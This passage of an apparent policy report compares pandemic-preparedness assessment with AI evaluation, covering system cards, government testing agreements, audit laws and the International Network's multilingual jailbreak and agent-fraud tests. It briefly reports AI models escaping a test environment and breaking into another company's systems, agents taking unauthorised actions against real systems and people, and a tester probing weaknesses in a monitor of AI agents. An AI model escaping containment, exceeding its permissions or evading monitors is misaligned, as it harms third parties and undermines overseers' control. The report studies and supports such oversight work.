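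Governments have begun to accept part of the complaint. The July 2026 draft of a UN declaration on pandemics, *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (United Nations, 2026), asked WHO to lead a review of existing tools and consolidate them where appropriate, to avoid duplication and "reduce reporting burden". It also called for monitoring that follows each country's own priorities. Having fewer tools would help small ministries most.

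### Answering to other governments

In a JEE, a state answers to experts. Other governments can read the report, but the state does not have to discuss it with them. The Universal Health and Preparedness Review adds that discussion. WHO's *Universal Health and Preparedness Review* defines it as a voluntary, transparent peer review, led by member states, in which governments regularly discuss one another's capacities on the principles of equal treatment and mutual accountability. It resembles the UN Human Rights Council's periodic review, in which every UN member in turn answers the others' questions about its record.

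In the invented country, the health minister would have to explain the missing procedures to other governments. A neighbour whose farmers trade poultry across the border could ask when the provincial vets will receive them. The minister may take that question more seriously than the same point in a consultant's report. The next year, the neighbour would have to answer questions too. If rich states also took part, the review would correct much of the imbalance in which states host assessors and which send them.

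Universal peer review of pandemic preparedness has spread slowly. The Independent Panel recommended it in 2021. In 2025 the Panel listed WHO's version among the tools that had not been tested under stress or were not working at scale, and in 2026 it reported that governments had been slow to accept the review. WHO is more positive and says that high-level engagement through the review has kept preparedness on political agendas.

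The panel does not explain the reluctance, but several features of the review probably contribute to it. The review is voluntary and adds to an already long list. It exposes ministers to scrutiny from other governments, including rivals, and does not itself bring a grant. Some governments also resist anything that seems to extend WHO's reach. At a UN meeting in September 2026, Italy objected that recent changes to the health rules expand WHO's role at the expense of national sovereignty (Fletcher, 2026, *UN Declaration On Pandemic Readiness Appears Headed For General Assembly Approval*). Italy was not speaking about the peer review, but a government with that view is unlikely to volunteer for it.

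One of the panel's interviewees, an academic in Asia, thought that national leaders pay more attention to neighbouring governments than to global institutions. The panel suspects that a regional form of the review would be more popular for this reason. Neighbours also share outbreaks and often languages, but they may be too polite to criticise one another or too hostile to do it fairly.

### The amended rules

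The IHR amendments that took effect in September 2025 change who oversees the rules more than what a state must score. Each state that accepted them must name a national IHR authority to coordinate the work across government, in addition to the focal point that sends reports to WHO. The amendments also create a coordinating financial mechanism and a committee of all the states parties. Previously, the parties had no standing body of their own to monitor how the rules were carried out.

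The committee cannot punish anyone. In 2025 the Independent Panel described it as facilitative and limited mainly to coordination and the new financial mechanism, and noted that states that break the rules face few or no consequences. A year later the panel hoped that the committee would use its near-universal membership to reform what states measure, for example by adding tests of how systems work in practice. The committee could propose such a change, but governments would have to agree to be tested more rigorously.

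WHO (2026) called the committee's first meeting for 31 August to 2 September 2026. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) set out a common EU position for the meeting, where the Commission expected states to adopt terms of reference for the committee and a smaller subcommittee. As the meeting opened, Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026) wrote *Draft ToR of IHR Implementation Committee Risks Compromising States Parties’ Oversight* for Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries. They criticised the drafts, including one for the financial mechanism, because they might weaken states' control over how the rules are carried out. The issue matters most to weaker states, because the committee gives every party a seat and is one of the few places where they have equal standing with their donors.

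According to the July draft of the UN declaration, the financial mechanism should coordinate existing sources of money, help build capacities and help make emergency money available quickly. It would not be a new fund. The Independent Panel wants it to show what funding exists and how large the gaps are. That would help the planners in the invented country find a donor for their eight exercises, but only if one were willing to pay.

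### The United States and the UN vote

The United States withdrew from WHO in January 2026, having already rejected the IHR amendments. It was still listed as a party to the IHR in August, so the older version, including the duty to report, would still apply to it. The withdrawal may matter more in practice than in law. CDC helped create the JEE, supplied experts for the African missions and was one of the missions' three main funders. It can still help countries directly, but WHO has lost one of its largest contributors, and other donors are also cutting aid.

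The number of JEEs had not fallen by the end of 2025, but the withdrawal had not yet taken effect. The mission to Papua New Guinea in August 2026 shows that WHO can still put together a team without American experts, at least in a region with willing neighbours. The larger risk comes after a mission, because a list of 60 priority actions is much less useful to a poor state if the usual donors have left.

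The July draft named domestic budgets as the primary source of money for preparedness and called for less dependence on aid, but it also urged more development assistance for poorer countries. A government that struggles to pay for two provincial exercises will find it hard to fund preparedness mainly from its own budget.

World leaders were due to adopt the non-binding pandemic declaration by consensus at the UN on 25 September 2026, but objections from the United States and a few other states prevented it. The US representative complained of "divisive ideologies" in the text and of references to unfinished talks on sharing samples of dangerous germs and the resulting benefits. On 12 October the General Assembly adopted the declaration by 153 votes to 3, with Argentina, Israel and the United States against and New Zealand and Paraguay abstaining, according to Global Issues' *General assembly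 adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus* (2026).

Friends of the High-Level Meeting, a coalition that includes the Independent Panel, welcomed the vote but criticised parts of the text. Its statement, *We Applaud the Adoption of The Political Declaration* (2026), notes that the text recognises the $15 billion gap but contains few concrete, measurable or time-bound commitments. The coalition had already complained, in Health Policy Watch's *Here is the ‘Final Text’ of UN Political Declaration on Pandemics*, that the July draft ignored gaps in the monitoring of finance and of how well systems work in practice.

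The coalition did win an earlier deadline. The July draft would have allowed almost five years before a progress report, and the adopted text brings the review forward to the General Assembly session that opens in September 2028. By then, the African countries that had their second evaluations in 2023 will be due for a third.

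## Who reports and who checks in AI evaluation today?

AI evaluation involves two kinds of claim that people easily confuse but that need separate checks. A developer may claim that its new model cannot help criminals break into a computer network, and a government may claim that its testers are good enough to find out whether that is true.

Most reporting and checking today concerns AI developers. There seems to be no agreed list of the abilities states need to test AI, and no regular outside review of which states have them.

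### What developers publish about their own models

When a large developer releases a model, it usually publishes a test report, often called a system card. The company chooses the tests, runs most of them and writes up the results. It may also invite outsiders to test the model. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) explain in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that these outsiders have mostly worked through an external interface before the release, without seeing the company's internal systems.

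Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies rarely publish the exact conditions of a test, and that readers cannot tell whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. Outside testers with deeper access usually work under private contracts, and the developer can influence when they test, what they test and what they publish. Suppose a company reports in a system card that its model solved 30% of the puzzles in a hacking test. Nobody else can repeat the test without knowing the number of attempts, the time limit and the tools the model had.

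The most organised form of company self-reporting grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 group of large, rich democracies began in 2023. The process produced a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, and since February 2025 they have been able to report in a common format on how they follow it. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs the scheme and received 25 reports in the first round, according to OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. In May 2026 the OECD launched a simpler version to attract smaller firms. Organisations can now submit reports at any time, and OECD (2026) invites them to update them every year.

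By late November 2026 the OECD listed 60 reports, 35 of them from that year. At least 15 of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 did so again, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The list also includes a Korean preparatory school and the Paris transport operator. No company from China, Africa or Latin America is on it.

The OECD warns that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" the Hiroshima reports, and that taking part does not certify that a company follows the code. Hiroshima reporting seems to be the closest AI equivalent of State Party Self-Assessment Annual Reporting (SPAR), because the reporter describes itself and an international body publishes the answers. But SPAR makes states choose between five described levels, and nearly all of them report. Hiroshima reports consist largely of written answers, so outsiders have no scores to compare. A company with poor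 practices can also choose not to report.

### One model, two scores

A developer and an outside tester can publish very different scores for what looks like the same model. In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3 and reported that it had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch AI, the research group that built FrontierMath, tested o3 after its public release in April 2025 and got a score of about 10%.

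Chance cannot explain the difference. The older version of the test had 180 problems and the newer one 290, so the scores correspond to about 45 and 29 correct answers. If the same model took two equally hard tests of these sizes, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 7 percentage points.

OpenAI's and Epoch AI's tests of o3 differed in several ways. OpenAI had let the model use a great deal of computing power on each problem, and Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might also have had better supporting software. The two sets of problems were not identical. The public o3 was a different version, which OpenAI had tuned for everyday use and which ran with less computing power. OpenAI's December chart had also included a lower score, for more modest settings, that was close to Epoch AI's later result. So both organizations could have reported their results honestly, although most people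 remembered only the higher score.

Epoch AI was not fully independent of OpenAI either, which had paid for the creation of FrontierMath and had access to many of its problems and solutions.

The scores are long out of date, but the causes of the gap resemble those in health, where the old questionnaire and differing standards of evidence probably explained more than dishonesty did. The incentives differ in AI, though this is again an inference. A state usually wants a higher preparedness score, unless it is applying for a grant. A developer wants a higher score in mathematics, but it may prefer a lower score on a test of whether its model can help build a weapon. An outside tester who gets a lower result than the developer may therefore have caught an exaggeration, or may have tested badly. On a dangerous ability, the worrying case is an outside result higher than the developer's.

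### Testing by agreement

The governments that test the most advanced models mostly do so with the developers' consent. Britain's AISI has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which share models with it before release, according to an article from CEPA, a think tank in Washington. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all. OpenAI might have found some of them on its own, but this is good evidence that outside testers with early access can improve a product.

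AISI tests the models that companies choose to submit, and it cannot order a company to change or delay a model. It publishes findings and its testing software, Inspect, so other governments can see some of its methods.

In the United States, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, adding to earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the model itself can do. Some testing may take place in classified settings. The announcement does not list the models evaluated or the results.

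On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order creating another voluntary arrangement, this one for early government access to new models, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). Officials must develop secret tests of AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks and use them to decide which models the arrangement covers. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected partners. This part of the order cannot be used to create compulsory licensing, according to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

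As in a Joint External Evaluation (JEE), the party under review agrees to be examined. But a JEE report covers every technical area and WHO publishes it, while the public usually learns only part of what government AI testers found. The developer can also choose which governments test its model. When Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous to release, AISI was the only body outside the United States with access to assess its safety, according to CEPA. Other governments had to rely on what AISI and the company published.

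### What the law requires of developers

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills of places that host no developer of the most advanced models but influence how people use them. The twenty include the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. The study found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI in sixteen of the twenty.

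Ninety of the provisions record self-assessment, in which an organisation checks itself, and 30 allow an independent third party to do the checking. Some provisions offer a choice and belong to both groups. At least 16 therefore mention neither, and some of those place the work on a public authority. Only six of the 136 are in binding law, and four of those six require somebody to carry out a test or check. Two reach the company that built the model, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's framework law. (The paper's abstract counts only the EU here, but its detailed results include Korea.)

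The provisions are also vague about results. The most common kind, safety testing, accounts for 21 of them, but most of these name a test without defining what would count as passing. Only two provisions, one in the EU's code of practice and one in AISI's published approach, call for tests of how much a model adds to what a person could already do. A company could follow much of this guidance and still choose an easy test.

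These numbers describe the texts of documents and don't measure behaviour. An advisory guide counts as much as a statute, and a document with many short sections can contribute more provisions than a strict law with only one section. A Japanese expert told Schwab and her co-authors that companies treat a ministry's guidance as an instruction they must obey, so a voluntary test in Japan may be harder to avoid than the count suggests.

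The EU's rules go furthest. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that carry systemic risk must evaluate them, including by testing them as an attacker would. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers may still run the tests themselves. The EU's AI Office can demand information and impose fines. Schwab and colleagues found that the Office was the only evaluation body in their sample that could act on its own findings.

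Charnock and colleagues quote a separate code of practice, which requires that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". The requirement applies only to companies that sign the code, and the code allows exceptions. A company may skip external evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it has searched for a qualified evaluator without finding one. Because of the second exception, the shortage of good testers has legal as well as practical consequences.

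Illinois has gone beyond the EU on this point. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed on 6 July 2026, makes it the first American state to require independent audits of large AI developers. The requirement begins on 1 January 2028, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). It applies to companies that develop the most advanced models and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For a company of that size, the higher fine is at most 0.6% of a year's revenue.

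Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. So the public will see the developer's summary but may never see the auditor's full reasoning.

An Illinois audit checks whether a company has kept to its own published safety framework, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. A company that promises little could therefore pass more easily than one that sets demanding standards. New York's legislature had passed a similar audit requirement but dropped it during negotiations that the industry strongly influenced. In health, WHO wrote the capacity levels and applies the same ones to every state, which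 at least keeps states from choosing their own standard.

### Auditors inside the company

Brundage and colleagues propose to replace this mixture with regular audits by private bodies that are independent of the developers. The auditors would examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes decisions about safety. The proposal defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Brundage and colleagues describe this as the best of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI. At the second level, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's statements. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but neither of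 the top two levels is feasible yet.

The scale resembles the five levels of a JEE, but it grades the depth of the audit rather than the company's safety practices, so a company with excellent practices could still have a shallow audit. JEE scores don't show how thorough the evaluation was, so a reader who sees a 3 cannot tell whether the team visited a province or stayed in the capital.

Many of the proposal's co-authors work for organisations that could be hired to do such audits, which gives them an interest in the idea. The paper does address the problem that developers would normally pay their own auditors. It recommends rules against developers seeking out lenient auditors, research into other ways to fund audits, and a body that audits the auditors.

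Outside testers have begun to work inside companies on a small scale. In March 2026 one employee of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI after its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The visitors could not question the model involved, and they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

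Charnock and colleagues, who describe both visits, want such access to become continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Under their proposal, the developer could remove sensitive details from a report but not unfavourable findings. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit outside evaluators on similar terms, but these are still promises. In the pilots, much depended on what the host let visitors see.

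### What states report about their own ability to test

None of these arrangements shows whether a government can test AI well, and AI evaluation seems to have no equivalent of the core capacities in the International Health Regulations (IHR). The International Network completed a guidance document in July 2026 on how to run a good test, but it does not cover which staff, computers and legal powers a government should have. The Network's joint testing exercises are meant to improve methods, not to grade members.

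States have some duties to report on AI, but on other matters. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, the only binding international treaty on the subject, obliges its parties to report periodically on how they carry it out, but it contains nothing specific to general-purpose models. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, comes closer to SPAR. Every two years, member states must tell the European Commission how much money and staff their national AI authorities have, and whether these are adequate. The Commission passes the reports to a board of member states, which can discuss them and make recommendations.

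This is a self-report on capacity followed by a discussion among peers, but it covers only 27 countries. The national authorities mainly supervise particular uses of AI, such as software for hiring or medical care, while the AI Office in Brussels supervises general-purpose models. An honest report could therefore show that a state has well-staffed regulators without showing whether anyone there could run the break-in test.

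Outsiders have occasionally assessed individual testing bodies. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, recently judged that AISI has done "world-leading work", according to CEPA. That opinion is useful, but it covers only one institute and gives no common scale for comparing it with others. Testers also sometimes disclose their own failures. In July 2026, AISI reported that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions against real systems and people during its tests, with nineteen such events in ten test runs. Because this was the institute's own report, a government that disclosed fewer of its mistakes might look more competent.

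Sources disagree even on how many states have a testing body. OECD's *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a blog post that gives its authors' own views, puts the number at 11. CEPA's article names 14, the ten founders of the Network plus Germany, Brazil, Israel and China. Schwab and colleagues also count 11, but their sample leaves out the United States and China. They include Switzerland, which CEPA does not mention, and have no entry for Brazil, Israel or Kenya, although all three are in their sample.

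The method explains some of this, because Schwab and her co-authors recorded a body only if a law or policy document in their collection named it. They recorded its legal powers but not its staff, budget or technical skill. So Kenya can be a full member of the Network and still be missing from a list of states with an evaluation body. Neither its membership nor its absence from the list shows what its testers can do.

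### Scoring states from outside

Several organisations assess how ready states are for AI, but they mostly look at readiness to use or regulate it. UNESCO published its Readiness Assessment Methodology in 2023 to help states apply its recommendation on the ethics of AI. Experts work with the government and answer questions about law, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technology and infrastructure. They produce a country report with recommendations but no overall grade. This is the existing tool most like a JEE because insiders and outsiders work together. But a country could do well in all five areas without employing anyone who knows how to test a model.

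Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, uses published data and desk research to rank governments by how well they could use AI in public services. The 2024 edition of its Government AI Readiness Index covered 188 governments with 40 indicators, such as whether a country has a national AI strategy.

The World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, published an assessment in November 2026 that comes closer to testing. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) covers 24 countries and uses only public documents, much as the Global Health Security Index does in health. Researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, grouped into 22 indicators, and placed the country in one of five tiers on each indicator, from S (highest) to D (lowest). They did not add up the tiers or rank the countries, and they warn against reading the results as a ranking.

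One of the 22 indicators covers the ability to test models and systems for dangerous behaviour. It is based on published results from red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a particular model misbehave), arrangements for safety checks before release, published results from testing whole systems or agents, and official guidance on methods.

| Tier | What the country needs |
|---|---|
| S | Red-teaming results, checks before release and system test results |
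| A | Red-teaming and system test results; or checks before release, system test results and guidance |
| B | Red-teaming results; or checks before release with either system test results or guidance |
| C | Any one of checks before release, system test results or guidance |
| D | None of these |

If a ministry with no testers publishes a guide to red teaming, its country reaches tier C. If a local university then publishes the results of red-teaming one foreign model, the country moves up to B, although the government still cannot test anything. The other indicators do not record how many testers a government employs, how much computing power those testers have or which unreleased models they can examine, either.

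The indicator also mixes the two claims separated at the start of this section. It counts companies' own system cards and safety reports as evidence, along with results from any domestic institution. A country with a large AI developer can therefore earn a high tier from the developer's tests of its own products. Another country might have better public testers but get a lower tier because no local company publishes such reports.

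The method has strengths that the health forms lack. Researchers record the document behind each answer, and for questions about whether rules are put into practice, they look for evidence of action, such as an exercise or an enforcement decision. They publish the rule for each tier, so anyone can check a result. But they count missing evidence as a "no", which penalises governments that publish little. China is one of the 24 countries, and the drafting team came mostly from Chinese institutions. Readers may therefore want to check China's entries first, as they might with the United States' entries in an American index.

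Fewer than 40% of the countries, at most nine, reached tier S or A on the testing indicator. High-income countries did better overall than the others. The eight upper-middle-income countries performed similarly to the three poorer ones, Egypt, Ethiopia and India. Three countries are too few to support a conclusion about poorer states, and the assessment leaves out Kenya, although Kenya belongs to the International Network.

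## What do weaker states do in international AI tests?

The International Network has published three joint testing exercises, and Kenya is the only weaker state recorded as taking part. Its staff translated test questions into Swahili, judged the answers and, in the latest exercise, wrote their own test tasks. No published document shows that they ran a model. Kenya's relative poverty may not explain its role, since Canada's record is almost the same, and outsiders can't tell who chose either country's role.

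### Three institutes test one model

The first exercise was a trial run before the International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its founding meeting in November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download, on three public sets of questions. They wanted to learn how to test together, according to the Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, so it didn't matter much that two of the sets were probably too easy to tell good models apart.

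All three institutes gave the model the same school mathematics problems. The Americans reported a score of 96.4%, the British 94.8% and the Singaporeans 89.9%. The teams then shared their code and records and traced the difference to how long an answer each team had allowed and how its software picked the final answer out of the text. After Singapore corrected these settings, its score rose to 96.2%.

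Even when three well-equipped institutes gave the same model a reading test, its scores ranged from 73.3 in Britain to 82.7 in the United States. The American team had spent more time on its instructions and had asked the model to reason step by step.

The United States also tested the model in 14 languages, and it did much better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba. The other Network members gave "input" to the pilot, but its report does not name them, and there is no record of an African institution helping to interpret the results for African languages. In a later discussion, members suggested that working with native speakers could make such tests more balanced, and the next exercise tried this.

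### Ten languages

The second exercise, which Singapore and Japan led in February 2025, tested whether models refuse harmful requests equally well in ten languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that the members divided the work and together translated more than 6,000 prompts, up to 699 for each language. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, other crime, theft of intellectual property, and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules.

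Singapore ran all the prompts on two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model acted as an automated judge and labelled each answer acceptable or unacceptable. Singapore then sent the answers to the other members with written instructions, and each member had people judge the answers in one to three languages. Kenya judged the answers in Kiswahili. Where a person and the automated judge disagreed, the person's label counted.

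On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Most other languages scored slightly below English, and none trailed it by more than about 10 to 15 points. The models were weakest against jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of them gave acceptable answers only about half the time. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by as much as 31 points on some kinds of harm. The models sometimes began with a warning but then gave part of the harmful instructions. The published results come from a single run, and most languages had only a few annotators, so small differences between languages mean little.

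The annotators also found faults in the questions. The Canadian team, which judged the Cantonese answers, noticed that one prompt treated T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as a protected work, although its copyright in Canada had expired. Someone who didn't know Canadian law could have marked a harmless answer as unsafe.

In a separate part of the exercise, Britain tested whether Mistral Large could break into computer systems. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes two sets of tasks, one public and one that France had developed for its own use. Britain ran 130,000 attempts on the French set. Kenya and Singapore would similarly divide the work of supplying and running a test a few months later.

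### Agents and fraud

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on hacking. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on both.

Kenya's role grew in this exercise. It contributed ten of the fraud tasks, about one in eight, on topics including phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) and impersonation. Members adapted most of the others from public test sets. Kenya's ten seem to be the only tasks that a member wrote for the exercise.

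An invented example shows how the work passed between governments. A Kenyan official writes a task that tells the agent to text a woman, posing as her mobile phone company, and ask for her PIN. He also builds a messaging tool that only simulates sending texts. Members translate the task into the other languages. Singapore gives it to the two agents under test and records every step they take. Two more models judge whether each agent behaved safely. A Kenyan annotator then reads the Kiswahili records and decides whether each agent refused, as it should have, or started to write the message. Singapore collects all the members' labels and leads the analysis.

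Two agents each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The better agent passed 46% on average (33% to 57% depending on the language), and the other passed 23% (14% to 35%). These pass rates were much lower than in February, but the two exercises used different models and tasks. An agent could also fail without doing harm. It failed if it refused a harmless request, and could fail if it was unable to use the tools, which happened in about 30% of the harmless tasks in English. The agents' average pass rate was slightly higher in English, but only one of the two did better in English.

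Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). They gave two models 119 puzzles and ten attempts at each. Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped to analyse the results. A much cheaper version of the test would have produced nearly the same results, which could help institutes with small budgets. One model used up its whole text allowance in about 81% of its failures on the harder puzzles, but doubling the allowance hardly raised its success rate. Ten attempts at each puzzle also gave little more certainty than five.

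### Who decides and who runs the test

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes design authority, the power to decide what a test covers and how, from infrastructure authority, control of the computing power, data, money and model access that the test runs on. An institute can have one without the other.

Design authority also comes in degrees. An institute with framework authority sets the rules, such as what counts as harm and how to score an answer. An institute with content authority contributes tasks, data or languages under rules set by others. By this account, Kenya had neither in February but had some content authority in July, when Singapore set the rules and ran the tests.

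Adan and colleagues recorded the role of every Network member in each exercise. The United States took no part in the third exercise, although the testers used its version of the harder hacking puzzles, so there are 29 records. Seven of these are nearly empty because the pilot report names only the three leading institutes, so the pattern rests on the other 22.

| Member | Pilot, November 2024 | Languages and hacking, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
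|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| United Kingdom | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| United States | Led and ran models | Contributed | No part |
| Japan | Not recorded | Led and ran models | Contributed |
| Australia | Not recorded | Ran models | Ran models |
| France | Not recorded | Contributed a test | Ran models |
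| South Korea | Not recorded | Contributed | Ran models |
| EU AI Office | Not recorded | Contributed | Ran models |
| Canada | Not recorded | Contributed | Contributed |
| Kenya | Not recorded | Contributed | Contributed tasks |

Every institute that led an exercise, or part of one, also ran models in it. Running models allowed an institute to pursue its own questions. In July, France tried different instructions for the automated judges on a model it hosted itself. South Korea tested whether larger models behaved more safely and found that they usually did. Of the four members that designed something new in July without leading, only Kenya had no record of running a model.

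Adan and her co-authors classify Kenya's role in both exercises as "extractive collaboration", their term for work in which others hold the infrastructure and most or all of the design authority. They also applied the framework to African projects outside the Network and found that teams with design authority alone had at most partial independence. They acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence.

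"Extractive" is a harsh label for the joint exercises. By the same rule, Canada's role would also be extractive, and few people would describe a wealthy G7 country that way. Authority over the framework also wasn't the only power that mattered. Kenya could not decide what the exercise would test, but the published pass rates for Kiswahili depended on its annotators' labels, even where both automated judges disagreed.

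### Does poverty explain Kenya's role?

Kenya, the Network's only poorer member, did not run models. One poor member is too few to test whether a lack of money was the reason, and the other members' records don't fit that explanation well.

Canada has no recorded model runs in any exercise either. It translated and judged Cantonese and Farsi in February, judged Farsi again in July, and helped to analyse the hacking tests. Other members' roles changed from one exercise to the next. Japan ran models in February but not in July, while France, South Korea and the EU did the reverse. The members probably divided the work by convenience, interest and available staff time, since these governments are unlikely to have gained or lost the ability to test a model within five months.

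Computing power alone is also unlikely to be an obstacle in the language exercise. The version of Gemma 2 that the members tested can run on a single well-equipped server. Singapore's testing software is free, and the exercise's questions are public.

There was also a good technical reason for one institute to run every test. The pilot had shown that three teams could get different scores from the same model because of small differences in their settings. After the second exercise, members reported that a common format had saved time and made results easier to compare. But central testing can also make errors harder to detect. Singapore discovered the error in its mathematics score only because two other institutes had run the same test. If Singapore had run it alone, the members might have published the incorrect score of 89.9%.

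Poverty may still have played a part. Adan and colleagues report that Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but they found no public record of dedicated computing power. Australia drew on five outside research groups for the second exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). A rich country with a small institute can borrow engineers from its universities and firms. That is probably harder in Kenya, although nobody has compared the two.

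Adan and her co-authors stress that their records come from published documents, in which the leading institutes may have described their own work more fully than others' work. They cannot tell whether Kenya or Canada asked for its role, agreed to it or had no choice. They plan to interview the people involved, which could settle the question. The exercises are also a poor guide to a government's AI evaluation capacity, since a score based on the 29 records would put Canada last, below Kenya.

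### Automated scoring in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili

In the July exercise, one of the two automated judges disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili across most kinds of task. The automated judges were usually more lenient than the annotators. In one case, they rated an instruction for an agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one as harmless. Without human annotators, the agents would probably have looked safer in Kiswahili than they were.

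Adan and colleagues point out that the judges performed worst in languages whose speakers had the least control over the exercise. Kenya did not run the tests, and India, where most speakers of Telugu and Hindi live, is not a Network member. Adan and colleagues do not claim that the lack of control caused the errors.

The earlier exercise, in February, is a reason for caution about treating a lack of authority as the main cause of disagreement. Disagreement was highest for Japanese, at 18.9%, although Japan had helped to lead the exercise. Telugu came next, at 15.0%. Kiswahili should have done badly on that explanation, but it was not among the six languages with more than 5%.

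Other explanations are at least as plausible. The developer of one of the July judges claims support only for English. Some translations contained errors, and annotators differed in how strictly they judged borderline cases. The samples were also small. With 156 tasks, a disagreement rate of 30% is uncertain by about 7 points in either direction. The result for Telugu is more convincing because it was poor in both exercises, which used different judges. Models have been trained on relatively little Telugu text.

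The July result is good evidence that people who speak the language need to check automated scores. The members have since adopted this as common practice. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which the Network completed in July 2026, tells evaluators to compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample. Somebody has to provide those judgements for languages such as Kiswahili, so the Network needs members like Kenya for technical reasons as well as for fairness.

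The work also covers less than it might seem to. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, praise the Kenyan material in the July exercise as methodologically serious. But none of the harms it covers fit the six categories they examined, and they warn that readers may wrongly conclude that somebody has now checked the safety of AI in Kiswahili. The July tasks covered fraud and leaks by agents, but not harmful answers in ordinary conversation or jailbreaking. The February exercise did include jailbreaking in Kiswahili, but only with translated prompts and a single run.

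### The states that are absent

The Network's eight member countries outside the EU and the EU's 27 make 35 states, which leaves 158 members of the United Nations without a seat. Kenya is the only one of Africa's 54 UN members in the Network, and no country in Latin America or South Asia belongs to it.

Almost as many states are absent from AI governance in general. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI examined seven prominent initiatives outside the UN. Seven of the 193 UN members took part in all of them, and 118 took part in none. Most of the 118 were in the Global South, according to *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*, a summary by IISD, a research organisation that follows UN negotiations.

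That count dates from September 2024, before the Network existed, and is now too high. In July 2026, 29 countries founded the China-led World AI Cooperation Organisation, which had 38 members a month later, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). Membership does not in itself give a state a part in testing models. A weaker state that wants to learn from both American and Chinese testers may also have to choose between them, because the US government was drafting a letter telling 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps.

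States outside the Network can sometimes take part in tests through a member. Singapore ran a separate exercise in 2025 that covered nine Asia-Pacific countries and ten languages. Testers broke through models' safeguards more often in regional languages than in English, according to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026). *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) goes further by proposing a system centred on the United Nations, where every state already has a seat.

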